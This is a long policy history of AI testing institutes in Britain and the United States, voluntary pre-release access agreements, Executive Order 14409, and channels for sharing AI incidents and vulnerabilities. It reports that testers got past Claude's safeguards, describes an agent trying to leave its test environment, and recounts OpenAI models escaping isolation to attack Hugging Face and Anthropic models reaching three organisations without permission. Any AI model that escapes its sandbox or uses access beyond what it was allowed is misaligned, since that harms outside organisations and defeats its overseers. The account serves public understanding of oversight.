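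On 29 August 2024, NIST announced separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave its AI Safety Institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The agreements also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. NIST planned to work closely with the UK AI Safety Institute to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

The agreements left the firms to decide when to release a model and whether to act on the institute's feedback. The institute could not order a delay or impose a penalty, and either company could stop cooperating without breaking a law.

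The two institutes published their first joint test of a model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024. They had tested it before its release in October but did not publish the results until four weeks after it came out. The testers routinely got around the model's built-in safeguards with publicly known techniques. The institutes' report on OpenAI's o1 followed in December, about two weeks after the full version's release.

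The US testing centre still exists, but under its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### A broad consortium or a small group with access

These bodies began on two main kinds of terms. The Partnership on AI and the US consortium admitted many organisations and required little of them. The British institute and the US testing agreements involved a handful of developers, and their work extended to those developers' unreleased models.

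| | Partnership on AI, 2016–17 | Frontier Model Forum, 2023–24 | UK institute, 2023 | US consortium, 2024 | US testing agreements, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Five companies, then more than 30 organisations | Four developers, then six | A government office and partner developers | More than 280 organisations | A government office and two developers |
| First task | Discussion and best practices | Best practices and safety research | Testing advanced models | Methods for testing and managing risk | Testing new models before and after release |
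| Legal form | Charity | Trade association | Part of a ministry | Research contracts with a federal agency | Voluntary agreements with a federal agency |
| Money | Founding companies, later foundations too | Member fees | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and members' own contributions | Taxpayers |
| Access to unreleased models | None | None required | Promised by developers | None | Agreed with each developer |

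Deep access is hard to extend to a large group. An unreleased model is one of a developer's most valuable secrets, and each additional person who can use it increases the risk of theft or leaks. Testers also need time with a model, and a company preparing a launch is unlikely to wait for dozens of organisations to finish. British banks faced a similar limit and discussed named suspects with police in small meetings, while sending general alerts to everyone else.

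In a broad consortium, a hospital or an employer may notice harms that a developer's own staff would miss, and a testing method is more likely to become a common standard if many organisations helped write it. But a body with 280 members and no power to compel them can usually publish only what most of them accept. Access Now had met this problem at the Partnership, where it found that members disagreed too widely for the results to be useful.

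The US government could follow both patterns by asking 280 organisations for advice on methods and then applying those methods to the models of two developers. The wider group had no part in the testing, so a university that helped to design an evaluation could not see how an unreleased model performed on it unless the institute or the developer published the result.

The Frontier Model Forum fits neither pattern well. It was as small as the testing arrangements and had stricter rules for joining, but members had no right to examine each other's models. The firms shared what they had learned while keeping control of their own systems.

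### The argument over voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access had a good practical case in 2023. A law would have taken years, whereas the British Taskforce had promises of access within months of its creation. Sunak argued that governments should not rush to regulate something they did not yet fully understand, and testing models was a way to learn. Cooperation could also give testers closer contact with the engineers who knew a model best, which a company compelled by law might try to avoid. Anna Makanju, then an OpenAI vice president, similarly thought the Frontier Model Forum was well placed to act quickly.

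The British institute struggled to get the access that companies had promised. In April 2024, almost six months after Bletchley, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the institute anything close to pre-release access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-release testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The companies had agreed to testing in principle at the summit without settling which version of a model they would provide, for how long, or how testers would connect to it.

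Access improved soon afterwards. Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its first release in June 2024, and the institute shared its results with the Americans. The August agreements then made early access a regular expectation for two developers. This is some evidence that voluntary arrangements can improve with practice, and that the delays of early 2024 were partly logistical.

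Testers still had only partial access. The institutes cautioned that their first joint tests were preliminary and done in limited time. SecureBio had the same problem testing OpenAI's Astra model two years later. In each case, the developer's launch schedule limited how thorough the test could be. Testers who complained publicly also risked losing access to the next model.

The bodies of 1939 and 1979 could penalize firms that refused to take part. A stockbroker outside the association lost the trade discount, and a nuclear utility that left INPO would have lost its insurance. No one has documented a developer losing customers for declining to be tested in 2024, and competitors that agreed to testing gained nothing from it. The Labour government elected in Britain in July 2024 had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but it had not introduced them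 when it renamed the institute in 2025.

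## Government testing centres change name, task and partners, 2025 to 2026

The AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States set up in 2023 could not compel developers to do anything, and neither had a law establishing it that would protect it from a change of minister. In 2025 both governments renamed their institutes and dropped the word "safety". The British institute kept a large budget, and its findings still reach the public. The American one signed up more developers, but by November 2026 it had lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments, and its officials had been told to report informally to the White House.

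### From "safety" to "standards"

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The voluntary testing agreements signed by OpenAI and Anthropic under President Biden continued.

Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the renamed centre's duties as managing the agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, in theory, coordinating federal agencies on AI risks. Testing foreign models was the main addition. Congress had not written any of these duties into law, so Lutnick could change the centre's purpose without a vote. This is close to what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion, because the staff and the agreements stayed in place while the centre's purpose moved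 towards helping American firms compete.

The centre remained small. Congress gives it $10 million a year, and in 2026 it also had about $5 million from a federal loan. Its staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models follow human intentions. Transformer reports that many people consider its technical talent some of the strongest in Washington, but no federal agency or AI company is legally required to listen to it.

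### The consortium takes on innovation and adoption

The US government's other AI safety body, the consortium of more than 280 organisations, changed in May 2026. NIST renamed it the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. Its work now centers on measuring AI, encouraging innovation and getting more organisations to use the technology. NIST also gave it the job of promoting AI systems developed in the United States. Six task groups do the work:

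- one writes early drafts of standards for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements, which private standards bodies can then develop
- one builds tools for assessing the risks and effects of AI, for use in a NIST testing programme called ARIA
- one identifies gaps in the science of evaluation
- one looks for ways to fix weaknesses in language models, such as leaks of sensitive information, so that intelligence analysts can rely on them
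- one designs standard templates for documenting datasets, models and tests
- one shares methods for evaluating chemical and biological risks.

NIST restarted the last of these groups from the old consortium. The group on weaknesses in language models works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so security agencies take part in the civilian consortium too.

NIST also called for new members. ExecutiveGov reports that applicants must describe their expertise and what they would contribute, and that NIST will select qualified organisations on a first-come, first-served basis. This method is simple and hard to manipulate, but it does not balance AI companies against universities or civil society groups. Existing members can stay if they sign an amendment accepting the new terms. Members still work under the same kind of research contract.

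In July NIST added a separate programme to compare how well AI models perform, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST was expanding its work on how useful AI is while the White House was restricting what NIST's testing centre could say about AI's dangers.

### Three more developers and a deleted announcement

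In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the centre, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times.

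At about the same time, Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. This account comes from a senior Commerce official quoted by The Information, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports. If it is right, the Commerce Department itself gave the White House a role in running the centre, months before critics began to worry about its independence.

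In May the centre announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, raising the number of developers with such agreements from two to five. White House officials then told it to take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on AI and security, and the Commerce Department removed the details from its website without explanation. The removal did not cancel the agreements, and Transformer's sources said in July that the centre was still testing frontier models.

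### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. AI models that can carry out cyberattacks, such as Anthropic's Mythos, had unsettled the administration's hands-off approach to AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary process for testing how well models can hack. The government develops classified tests and sets the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask officials whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", who get it before other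 customers so that they can strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

| Task | Who is in charge | Who must be consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Building the classified tests and designing the voluntary framework | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
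| Deciding whether a model is covered | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and defence officials |

The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, helps civilian agencies and companies defend themselves against hackers. The order does not mention the testing centre, although the centre had been testing models before their release since 2024. The centre's parent agency, NIST, has a consulting role in designing the process, but the order does not name it among those the NSA must consult on a particular model.

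The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the day trusted partners receive the model rather than the day the public does. If a developer planned to give a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 October, the order would ask for access no earlier than 1 September, and a developer that gave officials access on 28 September would still comply. Even the full 30 days would be only slightly longer than the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard treats as a common minimum.

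The order also rules out using this process as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval of new models. In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray describes the result as voluntary in form but backed by significant new institutions.

Developers also had reason to think that refusing could hurt them, because the administration could hold up a model in other ways. By July it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and had delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the centre played only a small part in these decisions. The centre appears to have tested the restricted Anthropic model days before it went offline, and its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, the Treasury secretary and business leaders.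 The government had no settled process for basing decisions to block a model on test results.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued the same month, also left out the Commerce Department. Its 15 addressees include the energy secretary and the heads of the CIA and FBI, but not the commerce secretary.

### Testing without publication

Days after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried it out. The order was a victory for Cairncross and for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had argued that security should count for more in testing. Other officials were angry because they thought the order gave a new group a job the centre was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's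 AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together.

The centre continued to evaluate models internally. The agencies had 60 days to design the new testing process, so the stated reason for the pause might have been expected to expire in early August. That month, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. In November, the Associated Press found that the centre had still not resumed publication, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

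The government finished the testing framework on time. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, that it covers what frontier models could do in a cyberattack and that officials were discussing the next steps. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not published the framework. Classified tests require some secrecy, but a framework also covers things like how a developer takes part, how long officials have and what happens to the results, and much of that could be public without helping an attacker.

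In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although they get early access to some of the world's most capable models.

Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres work mainly for the government and already have secure buildings and staff. They do not depend on money from the AI companies, so they would have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. Security agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. The proposal would add time to a process limited to 30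 days. The assessors would also not be independent of the government, since the agencies doing the testing already employ them.

One result of the centre's work did reach the public through a partner, the data company Scale AI, which published DualChem on 28 October 2026. DualChem is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Models often answered a question even after recognising that the information could be misused, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

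The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale developed the benchmark with the centre's help under an agreement from February 2025. Working through a partner let the centre contribute to public research during the pause, but Scale is also a company that builds tests for governments and wants to build more. Because the centre cannot publish its own assessments, it has to rely on Scale to explain the results publicly.

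### A third name and a White House task force

The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026, apparently as a result of a presidential order. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official documents, as far as the law allows. According to IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), the order changes vocabulary but for now keeps the existing legal definition of AI. CNA was using the centre's new name by 12 October. Unlike the 2025 renaming, this one brought no obvious change in the centre's work.

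The more important changes concerned who was in charge. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. Its three vice chairs lead the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's research arm and the federal personnel office. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report to the president on subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties and standards for advanced models. The reported charter also includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to report security breaches to the government. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in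 mid-October that the Force had adopted its charter, so its report should be due in February 2027.

The Force advises on policy and does not test models. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that Trump's announcement did not indicate any authority or oversight duties. The Force has so far been given no role in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six companies signed with Trump in September. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Force lacked a lasting strategy approved by Congress.

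The Force could still decide the centre's future. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, said on 12 October that it was considering how the government could check companies' safety claims for itself. He suggested that independent auditors might report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify and enforce, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Verifying such claims requires people who can test frontier models, and the centre is the main civilian office that has them. Clayton, a former SEC chair, has suggested following the example of financial regulators, who worked out risk models with the industry.

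Also on 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to the people making decisions on AI. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who asked not to be named, reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

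Burns's replacement as director had already resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was running the centre in addition to his own job. An informal reporting line is hard for outsiders to check, because no published document sets out what the White House can ask the centre to do. Congress can question the commerce secretary about an office in his department, but it has less oversight of advice that officials give privately to the president's staff.

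### The British institute

Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes like fraud, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute lost part of its subject matter, as the American centre did, but it stayed in the same department and continued to test models.

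| In 2026 | US testing centre | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Less than a third of the British number | More than three times the American number |
| Leadership | No permanent director | Interim director since September 2025 |
| Published findings | Assessments stopped in June | Developers list its findings in their own reports |
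| Legal power over developers | None | None |

The British budget figure comes from two comparisons. The Associated Press put the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer, which included the loan, put British funding at almost six times the American total.

The British institute makes extensive use of its access to models. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that the institute found, and none that the American centre found. This is striking because the developers are American and the two governments have an agreement to share research and testing. The reports are weaker evidence about the quality of the American centre's work, because developers decide what to include and the centre may have passed on findings that officials did not want made public.

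Like its American counterpart, the institute cannot delay a release or fine a developer, but it has more influence inside government. It contributes to regulators' work and cooperates with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. The British government has also put someone from the intelligence world in charge of testing, as the institute's interim director used to be chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

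### Security agencies or a civilian centre

One argument for putting security agencies in charge is that the NSA knows more about hacking than a standards agency does, and much of what it knows is secret. Such knowledge helped Anthropic and nuclear officials build a safeguard that a company could not have built alone. Secrecy also protects the tests. Max Fenkell of Scale points out that models learn from tests that circulate widely, so governments need some that no model has seen. Security officials also help decide whether to restrict a model, so testers who work near them may have more influence on those decisions. Some people told the Associated Press that moving the centre closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money.

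Supporters of a civilian centre reply that it can share its findings with researchers and the public. Analysts think this is unlikely to continue if security agencies have more control. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan technical experts to do the work. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argues that the administration pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights by treating model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a fuller text of the Associated Press article, quotes him as saying that officials should explain such decisions in public.

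This argument is stronger because the order's classified tests cover only hacking, and AI models can cause harm in other ways. Sayash Kapoor, who studies evaluations, notes that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave. For example, checking only that an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made along the way. Open publication helps improve such tests because other researchers can find the flaws.

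OpenAI also takes the civilian side. In June it called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, praised the centre's tests and its relationships with leading companies. The centre depends on voluntary access, so developers' trust is valuable to it. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to prefer being tested by a body that cannot delay a release rather than by security officials who might try to, so its support is good evidence that the centre is easy to work with but weaker evidence that it is the better safeguard.

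David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI adviser, and others in the White House warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards. But a detailed report on how a model broke into a network might help a criminal do the same, whereas nobody can use a crash test to make other people's cars less safe. This risk is a good reason to withhold methods and to delay a report until companies have fixed the flaws, but a much weaker reason to withhold the fact that a test took place, its general result or the developer's response. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations also keeps its ratings secret, but executives and an insurer see and act on them. Outsiders do not know whether the American framework has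 a similar arrangement.

The British institute's example suggests that a testing body can work closely with intelligence agencies and still publish some of its findings. Its advantages over the American centre include more money and the prime minister's attention. It also tests models made mostly in another country, so its government has less at stake commercially when it reports a flaw. Transformer doubts that the United States could simply copy it, because the two governments work differently.

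Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress the centre's findings to please technology companies, but the Associated Press reported no case of this. Outsiders would struggle to detect such interference because the centre no longer publishes assessments they could compare with a developer's own account. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asks what role government testers have left if companies set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms to do more. The centre has more partner developers than in 2024, but its reduced independence makes it harder to judge the value of the additional partnerships.

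### Proposals to put the centre into law

Several members of Congress want to give the centre a legal basis. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee took up in late June 2026, would write the centre's existing duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million. House spending rules prevented supporters from asking for more. The bill also orders a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects that, if the bill passes, the centre could do "a little bit better, and a little bit more" of its current work. A president could still appoint a weak director or ignore the centre's findings, but would need Congress to change its duties.

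The more ambitious Great American AI Act, drafted by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and make the centre a separate office within the Commerce Department. The centre would license and oversee private organisations that audit AI models. Most Democrats objected to a provision that would override state AI laws. The sponsors had not introduced the full bill by July, so its supporters tried to pass parts of it separately.

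Some legislators have discussed moving the centre to the Department of Energy, the State Department or the Pentagon, because the Commerce Department's main job of promoting economic growth may conflict with safety. The Energy Department has national security laboratories and already works with AI companies on supercomputers. A move to the Pentagon would settle the argument between Cairncross and his critics largely in his favour.

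The Great American AI Act would come closest to giving the centre authority over developers, because it would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, but as drafted it would not require them to follow the auditor's recommendations.

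## Channels for sharing AI incidents and vulnerabilities, 2025 to 2026

Testing before release misses some failures, so developers and governments also need ways to warn one another about them. Six US developers have shared warnings privately since March 2025, and a federal clearinghouse has collected reports of software flaws since July 2026. In January 2026, California began requiring reports of the most serious AI incidents, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Over the same period, however, the US government closed two bodies in which companies and officials discussed cyberattacks.

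### What there is to share, and why firms hold back

Developers can pass on five main kinds of information.

| Kind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A weakness that someone could exploit | A prompt that gets past a model's safeguards |
| Threat | An attacker, or a method of attack | A hacking group that is trying to steal a model |
| Dangerous capability | Something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm | A model finds unknown software flaws without human help |
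| Incident | A failure or attack that has happened | A model breaks into another company's systems |
| Near miss | A failure that almost happened | An AI agent tries to leave its test environment and fails |

The word "vulnerability" causes confusion because it can mean either a flaw in an AI system or a flaw in ordinary software that an AI model discovers. A flaw in a bank's payment system matters to the bank and its software supplier, while a trick that defeats a chatbot's safeguards matters to other AI developers. Members of a channel built for software flaws may therefore have no use for a report about a chatbot.

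The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes voluntary sharing, which is continuous and runs in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specific event, usually because the law requires it. The Forum recommends voluntary channels for near misses, since legally requiring companies to report every anomaly could make serious cases harder to spot.

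Near misses can be very useful but rarely become public, as Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. An agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, but other organisations running similar systems need to know about it. The operators at Three Mile Island had likewise never heard about an earlier near miss in Ohio.

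One reason firms keep quiet is liability, because a company that reports a flaw creates a record that it knew about it. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research in *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms need more confidence that a voluntary report will not expose them to legal trouble. He pointed to SolarWinds, a software company that Russian hackers had used to reach its customers. In 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief over how they had described its security, then dropped the case two years later.

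Antitrust law also discourages sharing, because it limits what competitors may agree on. If two developers tell each other about a dangerous capability and both then delay their next models, a court might treat the delays as an agreement not to compete, even if the developers call them a safety measure. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish information that a company had given it voluntarily.

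Concerns about reputation and secrecy can also discourage sharing. A developer that admits a failure may lose customers to a rival that had the same failure and said nothing, and a detailed warning can reveal how a model works.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed their information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and is limited, like the Forum's other work, to severe risks. It has no separate category for incidents, so a failure would qualify only if it revealed a weakness, threat or dangerous capability.

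Only member firms receive the information, and they may use it only for safety or security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. If one developer warns the others about a new jailbreak, for example, they can test their own models against it and train them to resist it. The Forum has not published the full agreement. A commenter on an AI safety forum noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that outsiders therefore cannot tell whether or how the Forum will enforce it.

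Members of the Frontier Model Forum had shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum used this material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It reports that the exchange has made members' models safer, but it has not published any counts or described a particular fix. By contrast, Britain's taskforce of banks and police publishes totals of arrests and frozen assets.

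Neither the Frontier Model Forum's membership nor the formal scope of its information sharing had widened by June 2026. Meserole told Congress that month that the Forum still had the same six members and that all of them had signed. *FMF Information Sharing* listed the same three categories as in 2025. In February the Forum had planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and it was still working on this in May. xAI is not a member, so it does not receive the Forum's warnings, although the US government can test its models under an agreement with the company.

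Members may have stretched the scope in practice. *Frontier Model Forum*, a blog post citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began using the Forum in April 2026 to share ways to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese developers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Meserole argues that this is a safety problem because the copy acquires the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. But copying also costs the original developers money, and rivals that share information about whom to block come closer to conduct that antitrust law restricts. Meserole asked in testimony for more guidance on distillation in particular.

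The think tank CNAS (2025) expects voluntary sharing between developers and the government to be insufficient as developers have more to lose from openness. The Forum's agreement has a similar weakness, since a member gains little by describing its worst problem to five competitors. But the six members have the same technical problems, so they can act on a warning immediately, which some firms in a larger group could not do.

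### The planned AI-ISAC

The federal government wanted AI incidents and vulnerabilities to be shared more widely. In January 2025 its cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a guide to sharing them voluntarily with the government and other companies (CISA, 2025). In July the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed a dedicated sharing centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the US testing centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director.

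Each existing ISAC serves one industry, as FS-ISAC serves finance. The AI-ISAC would be the first to serve a technology that every industry uses. Developers could use it to compare threats and brief officials, who could then warn hospitals or power companies about a new kind of malware, for example.

That breadth also makes its job overlap with that of existing groups. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argued in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that those groups should do the work. Meserole told Congress that strengthening trusted channels would be faster than building new institutions. Both run channels that a new body might compete with, but duplication is a real problem because a security team that must file the same warning in three places may not file it at all.

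Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, shared the concern about duplication. In February 2026 he told reporters that the plan was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He had no timeline for finishing it, and officials were still weighing how to divide leadership of the centre between government and industry.

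### Gold Eagle

Five months later the administration launched a different body, a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws. Executive Order 14409, which also set up the voluntary testing of models for hacking skills, called for the clearinghouse, and the White House (2026) announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA.

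Gold Eagle addresses a problem of volume. AI models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may spend time on the same one. A report goes through these steps:

1. Someone submits a flaw to VINCE, an online platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs for the government. Anyone can do this, anonymously if they wish, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*.
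2. Gold Eagle removes duplicates and checks that the flaw is real.
3. Engineers from government and industry decide which flaws are most urgent and work on fixes.
4. Software makers and operators receive the details, and VINCE publishes the flaw with a suggested remedy.

Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything. CISA has also kept VINCE open for ordinary reports, so Gold Eagle supplements the existing system.

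The participants are hard to identify. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials declined to name the companies and described them as "open-source software partners" and infrastructure firms. According to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that developers of open-source AI models were included, but he did not name any either. A company that releases an AI model for anyone to download has a very different role from a volunteer who maintains a free software library. According to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026), Anthropic was expected to take part, and officials planned to use its Mythos model to look for flaws.

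The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking flaws, but it gave no figures. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) found that officials had still revealed little about how it worked. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged them to record a baseline for measuring results, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

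Moussouris doubted that the Carnegie Mellon group behind VINCE had enough analysts, and warned that a database of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers. Researchers outside the programme would also keep scanning whatever they liked. Alex Stamos, Corridor's chief security officer, argued that private companies were already doing the job well and that the government should rebuild CISA, which has lost staff and partnerships under Trump. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security company Chainguard have each started projects to coordinate repairs.

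Even sceptics saw some value in the last step. Government agencies know which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so they can tell a small water company which of a hundred repairs to make first. Gold Eagle could therefore help operators who receive its advice, even if most flaws are still reported directly to the software's makers.

The White House statement on Gold Eagle did not mention the AI-ISAC. Gold Eagle handles software flaws, while the AI-ISAC would also cover attackers and weaknesses in the AI models themselves. CISA, where Andersen had become acting director by August, has a part in both. The government could connect them, but it may find it easier to leave the AI-ISAC unbuilt once it has a working clearinghouse.

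### The Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026, around the time Gold Eagle launched, OpenAI was testing some of its models for hacking skills when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers store and share AI models and code. Hugging Face said the intruder reached some internal datasets and service credentials, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026).

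The chipmaker Nvidia said that when Hugging Face investigated, closed AI tools refused to help because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 actions by the intruder.

Within days Nvidia had formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, citing the breach as a reason. The National's *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (2026) reported that at least 38 companies had joined by 28 July. On 4 August more than 120 organisations from the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), through which firms could confidentially report incidents and near misses. SAFE would notify affected organisations, study what went wrong across the whole system and publish guidance. No single vendor would control its findings.

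SAFE responds to a gap in the existing channels. Krell pointed out that there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it should never have had. Gold Eagle could have done little with a report of the Hugging Face breach except handle any software flaws the models had used. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle's participants must also send active incidents through other channels.

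The breach may also have led other developers to examine their own tests more closely. Anthropic later discovered that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and in early August the UK AI Security Institute reported harmful activity by both companies' models against real people and organisations. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other organisations called on governments to share intelligence and coordinate their defences, according to The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter included no funding commitments. SAFE was also only a proposal, with an open request for help designing it. The breach therefore rapidly increased support for wider sharing but did not immediately create a channel that would have handled it.

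Nvidia had its own reason to publicise the breach. It was campaigning for open models at the time and could use the case to argue that closed models could be risky too. An incident can quickly bring many firms into a new group, but some may want different things from the group.

Developers can also warn the government directly. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some encryption methods, as ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* reports. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it about what to publish and when. The same week the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to encryption that can resist future quantum computers. Direct warnings can be fast and confidential, but other developers whose models might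 find the same weaknesses depend on what the two companies and the government choose to tell them.

### The 2015 law and its expiry dates

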